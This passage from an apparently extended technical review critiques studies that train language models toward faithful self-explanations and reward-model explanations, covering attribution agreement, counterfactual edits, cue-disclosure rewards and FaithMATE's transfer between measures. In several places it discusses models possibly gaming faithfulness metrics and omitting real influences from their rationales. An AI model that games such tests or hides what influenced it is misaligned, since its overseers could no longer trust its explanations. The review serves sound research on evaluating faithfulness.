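Having the untrained model explain the trained model's answers would isolate the change in answering, but Admoni and colleagues used only the three combinations in the table. They acknowledge the related limitation that the training pairs reflect the original model's answers, while training changes the model. Recalculating the attributions throughout training would keep the pairs consistent with the current model, but would require much more computation.

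### New datasets, and a cost in accuracy

Admoni and colleagues tested the LIME-trained models on CODAH and ARC-Challenge, which were not in the training data. When the trained model both answered and explained, the mean score rose in all eight tests, by 1.5 to 2.6 points. The gains on the training datasets were 2.2 to 2.9 points, so most of the effect carried over.

The control results were again more mixed. On ARC-Challenge, the larger model kept its whole gain when it explained the untrained model's answers. On CODAH, its explanations fitted those answers slightly worse than the untrained model's own explanations had. The score fell from 19.46 to 18.30 after training on ECQA and to 18.79 after training on ARC-Easy, with margins of about ±0.5. The CODAH gains in the full test therefore depended on the trained model's own answers.

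In the July 2026 version of their study, Admoni and colleagues claim that the training improves agreement "without degrading task accuracy". This is roughly true for questions from the training dataset, where accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, also changed by no more than a point. The larger model's results on new datasets support the claim less well.

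| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on CODAH | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.29% | 76.15% |
| ECQA | 77.70% | 73.85% |
| ARC-Easy | 80.94% | 73.46% |

The largest drop, from 81.29% to 77.70%, is about ten of roughly 278 questions. The other three are about one, six and seven questions. None of these drops would be convincing alone, and the smaller model showed no consistent change. But the larger model's accuracy fell in all four results, and its largest drop is more than three times the largest on the training datasets. The evidence is too weak to establish that the training harms accuracy or to support a general claim that it doesn't.

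### Other attribution methods do not confirm the gain

If the explanations reflected the answers more closely in general, a different estimate of influence should also show some improvement. Admoni and colleagues used LIME to evaluate models trained on gradient-ranked pairs. The eight changes in the mean Spearman score ranged from −0.48 to +0.40, with margins of about ±0.5, and half were negative. The gains were 1.1 to 5.2 points when measured with the method used in training. They report that improvements also largely failed to transfer from LIME to gradients, or to a third method that estimates Shapley values by sampling.

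This may be because LIME and integrated gradients appear to rank explanations of the same answer independently of each other. On 10,880 ECQA examples, the two methods picked the same best explanation of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings would agree this much on average, although Admoni and colleagues call it moderate agreement. Judged by integrated gradients, the chosen and rejected explanations in pairs ranked with LIME are therefore assigned almost at random.

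Admoni and colleagues argue that each method captures a different notion of importance, and that developers should choose the one whose assumptions suit their purpose. The example with the smaller of two inputs shows that such differences can be legitimate. But we would also see chance-level agreement if the differences among the five explanations were mostly noise under at least one of the methods.

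They also address the concern that DPO exploited quirks of the attribution method. Training used only the Spearman score, yet cosine similarity also improved, by up to 92.8%. They argue that measures not used in training would have got worse if the model had been exploiting noise.

This reply answers only part of the objection. It makes it less likely that the model exploited a peculiarity of rank correlation, but both scores compare the same two lists of word weights, so a quirk of LIME that makes the lists more alike can raise both. There is also no reason to expect that exploiting such a quirk would lower cosine similarity. The 92.8% figure is again an increase from a starting score near zero, since the score rose from about 1.1 to 2.1 out of 100.

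The control weakens the reply further. For the larger model on ECQA, mean cosine similarity under LIME rose from 8.05 to 9.72 when the trained model gave both the answers and the explanations, but only to 8.10 when it explained the untrained model's answers. Almost all of the improvement outside the training measure therefore came with the change in answering. This does not prove that the model exploited LIME, since a real change in how it responds to missing words could also raise LIME scores and leave gradient scores unchanged. But the gains mostly did not carry over to a different attribution method, which was the test that could best have ruled out exploitation.

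## Pairs ranked by counterfactual tests of the explanation

Another way to test an explanation is to change the feature it names and score the text again. If a response scored well because it was accurate, making it inaccurate should lower the score. Researchers have used such tests to rank explanations for DPO. In the main experiment, explanations written after this training passed more often on new inputs, for all three scoring models tested. At least about half of the gain seems to have come from describing the responses better, and the rest from learning what the scoring models reward.

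### A reward model that counts words

Suppose a reward model gives one point for every ten words and ignores everything else. It scores two responses to the question "When did the *Titanic* sink?" The first has 60 words, gives the correct year (1912) and scores 6.0. The second has 30 words, gives 1913 and scores 3.0. Someone who sees only the responses and scores might well conclude that the model rewards accuracy.

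To test this explanation, we add the feature to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one.

| Explanation | Feature added to the second response | Feature removed from the first response | Passes both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives the correct year | 1913 becomes 1912: 3.0 → 3.0 | 1912 becomes 1913: 6.0 → 6.0 | no |
| It is longer | 20 words of padding added: 3.0 → 5.0 | 20 words of padding cut: 6.0 → 4.0 | yes |

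The result depends on careful editing. If the editor had added a ten-word sentence with the correct year to the second response, its score would have risen to 4.0. If the editor had deleted a ten-word sentence with the year from the first response, its score would have fallen to 5.0. The false explanation would then have passed both tests.

### Explaining another model's scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this two-way test to build preference pairs for three public reward models. A separate language model, the explainer, receives a prompt and two responses, and is told which response scored higher. It then lists short descriptions, called mechanisms, of behaviour that may have raised the score, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it".

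He and colleagues first trained the explainer with SFT on 4,825 examples with mechanisms written by GPT-4o. For each of 4,000 response pairs, they sampled four lists of mechanisms from the explainer and removed duplicates. A language model checked that each mechanism was present in the higher-scoring response and weaker or absent in the other, and marked the relevant phrases. GPT-5.4-mini edited both responses around those phrases, and the reward model scored the new versions. A mechanism passed if adding it to the lower-scoring response raised that response's score and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowered that one's score, by any amount.

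Each DPO pair contained two explanations of the same verdict. The chosen text listed the mechanisms that passed, and the rejected text listed an equal number that did not.

The reward model's weights stay fixed, so only the explanations can change. In Admoni and colleagues' experiment, much of the gain in attribution agreement came from a change in how the model answered, which can't happen here. But this experiment doesn't test whether a model can explain itself. The explainer is a separate model with no access to the reward model's internal computations, so a high pass rate would show that it can predict what another model rewards.

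The table gives the percentage of mechanisms that passed both tests, before and after DPO, on 300 response pairs not used in training.

| Reward model | GPT-4o as explainer | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6 | 32.3 → 48.4 | 31.8 → 44.4 | 33.0 → 45.4 |
| Skywork | 35.0 | 27.1 → 41.4 | 25.5 → 39.0 | 27.7 → 38.0 |
| RM-Mistral | 38.1 | 38.0 → 42.9 | 35.9 → 45.3 | 39.9 → 45.3 |

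All nine results improved, by 4.9 to 16.1 points. Three training runs of one combination gave pass rates between 42.9% and 44.5%, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the improvements. After SFT, the explainers mostly did slightly worse than GPT-4o, whose mechanisms they had learned to imitate. They all did better than GPT-4o after DPO, though more than half of their mechanisms still failed.

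The test used a different editing model, GPT-5-mini, so the explainers had not simply learned the quirks of the model that edited the training data. But He and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each reward model and did not test any explainer on another reward model.

### Better descriptions or better causes?

He and colleagues also gave a judge model one mechanism at a time and the two responses in random order, and asked which response the mechanism favoured. This is close to a test of verdict consistency. The judge identified the higher-scoring response for 61–80% of mechanisms after SFT and 82–92% after DPO, a large gain on a measure that was not used directly to rank the pairs.

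A mechanism that describes both responses equally well, or describes the difference backwards, will rarely pass. An explainer can therefore raise its pass rate by describing the responses more accurately, even if it learns nothing new about what the reward model prefers.

We can roughly separate the two by dividing the pass rate by the judge's accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, the result rises from 44% before DPO to 53% after with the FsfairX reward model, and from 48% to 49% with RM-Mistral. Across the nine combinations, better description would account for about half to four fifths of the gain. This calculation assumes that only mechanisms the judge read correctly can pass, which won't always be true.

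A transfer test would help show what the explainer trained on FsfairX had learned. If it explained Skywork's scores just as well, it would have learned mostly general skills, or preferences that reward models share.

### Edits that change more than one feature

The *Titanic* example shows how an edit can also change the length. To guard against this, He and colleagues mainly have the editor center its edits on marked phrases and leave everything else alone. Two judge models rated these edits above 9 out of 10 on average. For removals, one judge gave them 9.3, compared with 8.0 for edits made without the marked phrases.

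Some of the edits they print nevertheless change more than the mechanism. In one example, the mechanism is "Directly answers the question before providing additional context", and the question is why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring response is muddled, saying first that cattle have wings and then that they cannot fly. The editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit moved the answer to the front, but it also made a confused response much clearer.

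Some features are also hard to separate from each other. One prompt asks for the solution of 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The higher-scoring response works through several steps and gets 24, while the lower-scoring one states 4 without any steps. The mechanism "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process" passed both tests, and removing the steps lowered the score by 3.59. The reward model evidently preferred a worked solution that was wrong. But an editor can hardly remove the steps without shortening the response, so we can't tell from the test whether the model rewards steps or length.

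Requiring success in both directions gives some further protection, because an editor who improves every text would fail the removal test. It protects less against an editor who improves a response when adding a feature and damages it when removing one. He and colleagues cite an earlier method, RATE, that corrects for such side effects by rewriting responses twice.

Random edits would be a useful control. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, and the two results were independent, 25% of mechanisms would pass by luck. He and colleagues did make random edits, but they measured only the quality of those edits, not how often the scores moved in the expected directions.

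### Real causes that leave others out

A mechanism can pass even if it explains only a small part of the difference in scores. In one example, two responses sort animals into predators and prey, and their scores differ by 3.68. The explainer names three mechanisms: labels or bullet points, extra context for each category, and explanations of ambiguous cases. Adding these to the lower-scoring response, one at a time, raised its score by 1.21, 0.74 and 0.30. Even if these effects added up, they would explain only 61% of the difference.

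In another example, the lower-scoring response describes a MacBook as having four legs. Adding each of the three mechanisms separately raised its score by a total of 12.76, nearly twice the 6.73 gap between the two responses. Their effects must have overlapped, perhaps because each addition corrected the same absurd claim. Adding all three to one response would show how much they explain together, but He and colleagues did not test this.

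Asking for several mechanisms per response pair makes the explainer less likely to miss an important cause, but the training doesn't reward a complete list. Hase and Potts use a broader criterion in counterfactual simulation training, which rewards a model's reasoning if it lets a second model predict the first model's outputs on altered inputs. An explanation that omits an important cause should do badly on inputs where that cause changes.

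### Learning which causes usually pass

Some of a reward model's preferences are predictable. He and colleagues used RM-Mistral's scores on 100 response pairs to derive 15 general preferences, including those for visible structure, ordered steps and a closing summary. An explainer could do fairly well by learning a few such preferences and naming whichever ones fit the responses.

To check for repetitive output, He and colleagues compared the three mechanisms the explainer gave for each response pair with one another. Only 0.9% of these comparisons found near-duplicates, but the explainer could still have given the same three mechanisms for hundreds of different response pairs.

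Their comparison with an older method is a better reply to this objection. In that method, GPT-4o chose three attributes for each response pair from a fixed list of general qualities such as correctness and clarity. Only 19–23% of these attributes passed both tests, so a generic list is not enough. A list of the features that most often passed in training would be a harder baseline to beat.

Learning common causes is not necessarily a fault, because if a reward model usually rewards padding, padding will often be the right explanation. He and colleagues used such explanations by adding unhelpful features, such as padding and overconfident wording, to responses that people had rejected. They then trained the reward models to keep preferring the better response. On a benchmark of features that fool reward models, the three models scored 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points higher than versions trained on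 an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

This suggests the explanations identified real weaknesses in at least two of the models. But He and colleagues used only mechanisms that had passed the editing tests, on response pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. The results therefore support using the tests more than trusting the explainer without them.

### When a model explains its own answers

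Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted text into multiple-choice questions and recorded whether a model's answer changed. The model then explained its answer to the edited question. It received a reward of 1 if it mentioned the insertion when the answer had changed, or left it out when the answer had not, and 0 otherwise.

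They used reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on the model's current behaviour, so they argue that pairs prepared once can't be reused as the model changes. He et al. avoid this problem because their reward models stay fixed.

Cheah and colleagues measured faithfulness by the correlation between influence and mention:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

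Here *a* counts influential insertions that the model mentioned, *b* influential ones it left out, *c* uninfluential ones it mentioned and *d* uninfluential ones it left out. If a model mentions 40 of 50 influential insertions and 10 of 50 uninfluential ones, φ = (1,600 − 100)/2,500 = 0.6. Half of the insertions in the data were influential, so a model would gain nothing by always or never mentioning insertions.

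Each insertion was either a single random word or an opinion that favoured a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The table gives φ before and after training.

| Insertion | Model | New questions, same datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Random words | Qwen3 8B | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Opinions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
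| Opinions | Qwen3 8B | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

All four gains are large on new questions from the training datasets. The gains transfer consistently to new datasets only for opinions, although Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer as consistent. For random words, φ stayed close to zero there, with margins of about ±0.07.

One possible reason is that the model can compare an opinion in the prompt with its own answer. If the teacher suggests A and the model has answered A, the opinion probably influenced it. The model can learn to make this comparison without knowing anything about how it reached its answer. It can't do the same with a random word, which doesn't suggest an answer. One way to test this explanation would be to include more questions where the model would have given the teacher's answer anyway.

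Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. In the results table of Cheah and colleagues, Llama reached 0.178 on random words after training on opinions, but only 0.057 on opinions after training on random words, barely above the 0.038 before training. They nevertheless report the 0.178 as the score on opinions after training on random words, and suggest that Llama may have learned a general rule linking influence to disclosure. Qwen showed no gain in either direction on the original datasets.

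The reward also counts any mention of the insertion as disclosure, even if the explanation doesn't say that the insertion mattered. In one of the paper's examples, a person in a hurry is giving directions. One option is to make sure the directions are accurate, and another is to give them in an organised fashion. When Cheah and colleagues put the word "tutorially" before "organized", Llama switched from the organised option to the accurate one. After training, it explained that the person would not worry about the directions being accurate or organised "in a tutorially fashion". This explanation received full reward because it contains the word, but it doesn't say that the word influenced the answer, and it argues against the answer Llama gave.

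Training shortened the explanations, especially those that did not mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues attribute this to caution, since a shorter text is less likely to mention something by accident. They found no significant increase in copying from the prompt.

They also tried SFT on yes/no questions about whether an insertion had changed the model's answer. The models got much better at answering these questions on the training datasets, but still did not mention the influences when asked to explain their decisions. A model may therefore be able to detect an influence and still leave it out of its rationale.

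It is unclear how much of the improvement reflects better explanations. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions were influential before training and did not update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that the model's decisions may have drifted towards the old labels, which would raise φ without making the model better at reporting what influences its decisions.

### Replacing steps in the model's reasoning

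Older work tests the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) introduced FRODO, which uses DPO to train one model to favour correct reasoning over counterfactual or irrelevant reasoning, and trains a second model to base its answer on the first model's reasoning.

Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025), in *FRIT*, built their pairs by testing each reasoning step. They replaced the step with an unrelated fact, let the model continue, and checked whether the final answer changed. If it did, they kept the original step. Otherwise, they deleted it and everything after it, and had the model write a new continuation with the same answer. The chosen text contains only steps whose replacement changed the answer. The rejected text is the model's first attempt with one random step replaced by an irrelevant fact.

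Both texts give the same answer, but one has an obviously irrelevant fact in place of a step. The model can fit the pairs by learning to avoid such facts, which it would seldom write anyway. Swaroop and colleagues rewrote each fact in the style of the step it replaced, so the model should not be able to identify it by style alone, though it still could by content.

They trained Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B in three rounds of 480 prompts, and made new pairs for each round because changes in the model can make old labels wrong. On held-out school mathematics problems, the share of steps that passed the test rose from 63.2% to 66.6% for Mistral. The share rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points for Mistral on two other datasets and for Qwen3 on all three, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

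The pass rate is also an ambiguous measure of faithfulness. Before training, Qwen solved 91.4% of the mathematics problems and Mistral solved 35.0%, but only 32.9% of Qwen's steps passed. A capable model may notice the irrelevant fact and work out the right answer again, which makes the original step look unimportant. A weak model may give a different answer on a second attempt even if its reasoning stays the same. Swaroop and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, so having the model continue from the unchanged steps would have shown how often this happened.

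Mistral's accuracy on the mathematics problems also rose, from 35.0% to 42.6%, and accuracy rose at least slightly in the other five results. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that greater faithfulness makes a model more accurate, but results for LIFT, a revised version of the method, suggest the opposite. LIFT measures how much the probability of the answer falls when a step is replaced, and its training can give more or less weight to the correct answer. With no weight on the correct answer, faithfulness scores were higher and accuracy was lower in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3 8B solved 39.2% of the mathematics problems with no weight and 86.7% with the recommended weight. A model can score well on such a test by depending heavily on its written steps, even if those steps are wrong.

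## Training on one faithfulness measure and testing on the others

A model trained on one test of faithfulness may become more faithful in general, or it may only get better at that test. Sun and colleagues examined this with FaithMATE, a framework that trains a model on one measure of faithfulness and then tests it on six. Testing on a new measure is the strongest kind of held-out test. Gains had mostly failed to carry over between attribution methods, but they usually carried over between these measures, though most were small. They also carried over when the model only imitated the preferred reasoning, so they can't all come from the contrast between good and bad reasoning.

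### Measures that corrupt the written reasoning

The experiment used Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models reasoned step by step and then answered multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science and supplies a relevant fact, and LogiQA, which tests logic. Sun and colleagues ranked the untrained model's chains of reasoning by one faithfulness measure and paired the most faithful with the least faithful. They trained one version of each model by DPO on these pairs and another by SFT on the most faithful chains alone. With five training measures, this made 60 trained models.

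One OpenBookQA question asks which wheel would stop a car quicker, one with wet, missing, worn or dry brake pads. A model might go through the options and finish with "dry brake pads provide the maximum friction". Four of the measures corrupt this reasoning and have the model answer again.

| Measure | Change to the reasoning | Faithful result |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut off a third of it, before it reaches the answer | Less confidence in the answer |
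| Adding a mistake | Replace a word with its opposite, such as "maximum" with "minimum" | Less confidence |
| Filler tokens | Replace every character with dots | Less confidence |
| Paraphrasing | Reword it without changing the meaning | The same confidence |

The score is the probability of the original answer with the full reasoning, minus its probability with the corrupted reasoning. Each probability is first divided by the total for the listed options. Suppose that with the full reasoning, the model gives "dry" a probability of 0.72 and the other three options a combined 0.08, so the share of the total for "dry" is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. When the reasoning is cut short, "dry" gets 0.48 and the others 0.32, so its share is 0.60 and the early-answering score is 0.30. If the share had stayed at 0.90, the score would be 0, which would mean the model did not need the missing text.

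A chain's score can't exceed the model's confidence at the start, so a chain that leaves the model only 50% sure can score at most 0.50, however much the answer depends on that chain. The best-scoring chain will therefore often be one that leads to a confident answer. Confident answers are more likely to be right, so the pairs can favour correct verdicts even though the ranking doesn't take correctness into account.

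Early answering and filler tokens may also measure almost the same thing. On LogiQA, cutting off a third of the reasoning lowered the untrained models' confidence by about 0.70 on average, as did replacing all of it with dots. Most of the effect apparently comes from the end of the text, where the model states its conclusion. On OpenBookQA, the drops were only 0.03 to 0.15, presumably because the models could often answer from the supplied fact.

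### Comparing word weights with Shapley values

The fifth measure, CC-SHAP, is a form of attribution agreement that uses Shapley values. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over every order in which the words could be added to the input. Suppose the output is 0 with neither "dry" nor "friction", 0.2 with only "dry", 0.4 with only "friction" and 1.0 with both. Adding "dry" first contributes 0.2 and adding it second contributes 0.6, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. By the same method, the Shapley value of "friction" is 0.6.

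CC-SHAP calculates these values once for the answer and once for the reasoning, then takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. This took about five minutes per question, so Sun and colleagues used it only for testing. Training on corruption measures raised the CC-SHAP score in 42 of 48 cases, by an average of 0.025 on OpenBookQA and 0.009 on LogiQA.

### Making the model forget a step

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) object to corruption tests because deleting a step from the text does not delete the knowledge from the model, which may reconstruct the missing step. They change the weights instead, training a copy of the model to assign a lower probability to one step of the reasoning. They then have the copy answer without any written reasoning. If the answer changes, they conclude that the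 model was using the knowledge in that step.

For a step *s* that follows a prompt *p*, the unlearning loss is

L = (2/β) · log(1 + (π(s | p) / π_ref(s | p))^β)

Apart from the factor 2/β, this is the DPO loss without the chosen text, so it pushes the step's probability down without pushing anything else up. A second term keeps the copy's predictions on other text close to the original model's.

Tutek and colleagues checked that unlearning had not damaged the copies more broadly. For Llama 3 8B on one set of science questions, unlearning reduced the probability of the targeted steps by 43% on average. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, 98% of the answers stayed the same, and a general knowledge score fell only from 63.9 to 63.8.

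An answer can also stay the same after unlearning because the model can reach it another valid way, or because the unlearning missed the relevant knowledge. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. Sun and colleagues use the share of steps for which unlearning changes the answer, so the score is 0.2 if the answer changes for one step out of five.

The unlearning and corruption measures can differ for good reason. Suppose a model would choose the dry pads even without writing out its reasoning. Cutting the reasoning has no effect on the answer, so the early-answering score is 0. But unlearning the step about dry pads may change the answer, which would give a high unlearning score. The model used the knowledge in that step but did not need to read it there.

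The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, submitted in July 2026, reprints the FaithMATE paper and adds a warning about this measure, citing a finding by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also affect the scores substantially. A changed answer may therefore reflect general damage to the model. Unlearning unrelated text of the same length would give a baseline to subtract.

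### Transfer between the corruption and unlearning measures

Training on a corruption measure raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the unlearning measure raised the other five measures in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable measure to train on.

The 23 of 25 excludes the Llama model trained by SFT because it did exceptionally badly on the corruption measures. Only one of its five scores rose, by 0.0001. Bad results are a poor reason to exclude it, since the count is meant to measure those results. With this model included, training on unlearning succeeded in 48 of 60 cases (80%), slightly less often than training on corruption measures did (83%).

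Separating DPO from SFT gives a clearer result.

| Training | Corruption measures to unlearning | Unlearning to the other five |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18 of 24 | 26 of 30 |
| SFT | 22 of 24 | 22 of 30 |

The recommendation therefore holds for DPO, but for SFT the counts point the other way.

The gains also differ in size. When Sun and colleagues trained on corruption measures, SFT raised the unlearning score by an average of 0.035, or three to four more steps in 100. DPO raised it by less than 0.01 on average and slightly lowered it on LogiQA. DPO training on the unlearning measure raised the four corruption scores by an average of 0.014.

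They also compare these gains with those from training on the unlearning measure directly, which they treat as an upper bound. On OpenBookQA, training on filler tokens produced 83% of the gain from direct training (0.040 against 0.048). But direct training does not set a real upper bound, because for the Qwen model trained by SFT on LogiQA, it raised the unlearning score by 0.081, while training on paraphrasing raised it by 0.122.

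A result like that suggests some of the gain comes from training on the model's own reasoning, regardless of which measure selected it. Training on randomly selected chains would show how much of the gain comes from this. Without that control, we can't attribute every gain on a new measure to better faithfulness.

The measures seem to share some signal, though. The unlearning measure and each corruption measure ranked the same chain as most faithful 15 to 25% of the time. If there were 40 chains per question, as the listed settings suggest, chance agreement would be about 2.5%. By contrast, the two attribution methods in Admoni and colleagues' experiment agreed only at chance level.

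Sun and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for two of the six combinations of model and dataset, Gemma on LogiQA and Llama on OpenBookQA. They describe 86 of the 100 intervals as significant transfer because they exclude zero. But 15 of those 86 are falls, and the 71 rises include those on the measures used in training. The intervals reflect only the variation from the choice of test questions, so the results of a second training run could differ by more.

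### How much did the rejected reasoning add?

Across all measures, the mean gain was 0.020 for DPO and 0.013 for SFT. DPO improved the measure it trained on in 29 of 30 cases, compared with 26 of 30 for SFT. Sun and colleagues conclude that imitating faithful reasoning is not enough and that contrasting it with less faithful reasoning guides the model better.

But DPO's lead in the overall average comes from a single test, adding a mistake on LogiQA, where scores rose by an average of 0.070 after DPO and fell by 0.028 after SFT. All the other published results average about 0.015 for DPO and 0.018 for SFT. The rejected chains evidently helped make the models more sensitive to mistakes in logic questions, but there is no sign that they helped on the other measures taken together.

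### Reacting to errors but not to rewording

Training on one of the four corruption measures raised another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA, or 67% overall. We would expect about half to rise if the changes were random. Training on a corruption measure improved the other corruption measures less often than it improved the unlearning score.

The paraphrasing score improved least often. When Sun and colleagues trained on added mistakes, it fell in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on OpenBookQA.

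The mistake and paraphrasing measures call for opposite reactions to a changed text. The model should become less sure of its answer if "maximum friction" becomes "minimum friction", but stay as sure as it was if the phrase becomes "the highest level of friction". A model that follows the meaning can do both, but a model can also raise its mistake score by reacting to any unfamiliar wording, which lowers its paraphrasing score. For Llama on OpenBookQA, DPO on added mistakes raised the mistake score by 0.095 and lowered the paraphrasing score by 0.016.

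Sun and colleagues suggest that stability under rewording is the more basic ability, and that training for sensitivity can damage it. In ten chains whose paraphrasing scores had fallen, they found that the rewording generally kept the meaning, so bad paraphrases are unlikely to explain the falls. However, in the one example they print, the score falls only from 0.0002 to −0.0010. Training on mistakes also does not always lower the paraphrasing score, which rose in four of six cases on LogiQA.

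### Reasoning that fits the answer better

To find out what DPO had changed in the text, Sun and colleagues took Qwen's chains for 100 OpenBookQA questions and read the 20 with the largest gains on each corruption measure. These chains came from only 27 different questions. Fifteen of the questions appeared in the lists for two or more measures, and for these the usual improvement was that the reasoning fitted the answer better.

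One question asks what decaying vegetation helps to make possible. The correct answer is gas-powered motors, because fossil fuels form from decayed plants. Before training, the model chose this answer but wrote that gasoline does not specifically relate to decaying vegetation. After training, it explained the link, and its early-answering score rose from −0.14 to 0.99. This is a gain in verdict consistency, which the ranking did not measure directly.

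In another case, better consistency made the explanation worse. On the question about brake pads, the untrained model wrote that dry pads give the most friction, then chose the wet ones. The trained model also chose the wet pads, but wrote that they increase friction because "water acts as a bonding agent". The early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. A reader could catch the untrained model's mistake by comparing its reasoning with its answer, but would have to know that the claim about water is false to catch the trained model's.

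Four of the 15 questions (27%) had wrong answers, compared with about 11% before training. The sample contains only the largest gains, so we can't tell how often training had either effect.

Other gains may have come mostly from rearranging or shortening the text. In the two chains that improved only on early answering, the original stated the key information early, while the trained version went through the options first. Moving the conclusion towards the end raises the score even if the model reaches its answer in the same way, though Sun and colleagues interpret the change as less post-hoc rationalisation. The eight chains that improved only on added mistakes shrank from an average of 899 characters to 730, and one wrong word affects the answer more in a shorter text with less repetition. In a separate check on LogiQA, however, the length of the reasoning changed little overall.

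Of the 20 questions with the largest gains on the unlearning measure, only one to three appeared in each of the other lists. Some of the chains for these 20 questions referred more clearly to the supplied fact, and others had hardly changed.

Accuracy rose in every case on OpenBookQA, by an average of 7.8 percentage points with SFT and 6.3 with DPO. The tendency to select confident chains may explain part of this rise. On LogiQA, accuracy rose in 17 of 30 cases, and the average change was less than 0.1 points for both kinds of training, although individual models lost up to 4.8 points.

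### Merging two trained models

Since each measure seemed to capture something different, Sun and colleagues also combined models trained on different measures. Each DPO run had produced an adapter, a set of changes to the weights that they could add to the original model. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the changes from two runs, the merged weights are

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂)

The table gives early-answering scores on OpenBookQA. The last column is the score we would expect if the two separate gains simply added up.

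| Model | Untrained | Early-answering adapter | Filler-token adapter | Both merged | Sum of separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.121 | 0.148 | 0.167 | 0.376 | 0.194 |
| Gemma | 0.097 | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.190 | 0.126 |
| Qwen | 0.026 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.121 | 0.105 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the jump to synergy between the two objectives, but a larger change to the model's parameters could also explain it. Suppose the parameter changes from the two objectives are the same size and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If λ and both merging weights are 1, the merged change is 1.7 times as large as either one. If the merging weights are 0.5 instead, it is slightly smaller than either one. The published results do not include λ or the merging weights, so we can't tell which case applies.

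The other Llama merges make a size effect plausible. The adapter for added mistakes slightly lowered the early-answering score when used alone, from 0.121 to 0.119, but adding it to the early-answering adapter raised the score from 0.148 to 0.307. All six merged Llama models scored higher than any single adapter, which would be surprising if success depended on the right combination of objectives. However, merging in Gemma's adapter for added mistakes lowered its early-answering score, which is evidence against a size effect.

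Results on the paraphrasing measure were worse than the untrained model's in all 18 merges, six for each model. This fits the idea that merged models react more strongly to any change in the text. Scaling up a single adapter until its change is as large as the merged one would test this directly. Sun and colleagues do not report the merged models' accuracy, which would also be useful to know. The thesis is more cautious about merging than the paper, concluding that merging can amplify some gains but does not guarantee stable transfer.

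### No reference for true faithfulness

All six measures are proxies for faithfulness. According to the thesis, FaithMATE can therefore show how the measures relate to one another but not which comes closest to true faithfulness. Two measures could also agree because they share a flaw.

The thesis adds that current measures mainly test the reasoning a model writes down. A marking model might base its score on the length of the answer as well as on its written reasons about the vinegar. Cutting or unlearning those reasons would change the score, so the rationale would appear faithful even though it never mentions length.

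Sun and colleagues prepared all their pairs in advance because they considered most of the measures too slow to run during training. The unlearning measure takes about 20 minutes per question, but early answering and filler tokens take about 0.04 seconds each. A developer could therefore recalculate those two as the model changes, although this would also give the model more opportunity to exploit their weaknesses.

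The experiment covers only multiple-choice questions, where a changed answer is easy to detect. Sun and colleagues warn that unlearning may not work for mathematics or code, because suppressing a number or an operator could disrupt unrelated problems. Early answering would be easier to apply to a judge model, since marks and choices also come from a short list, but the rationale would have to come before the score. Li and colleagues' rationales open with the mark, so cutting off the end would leave the mark in place, and the test would show little effect whether or not the reasons mattered.
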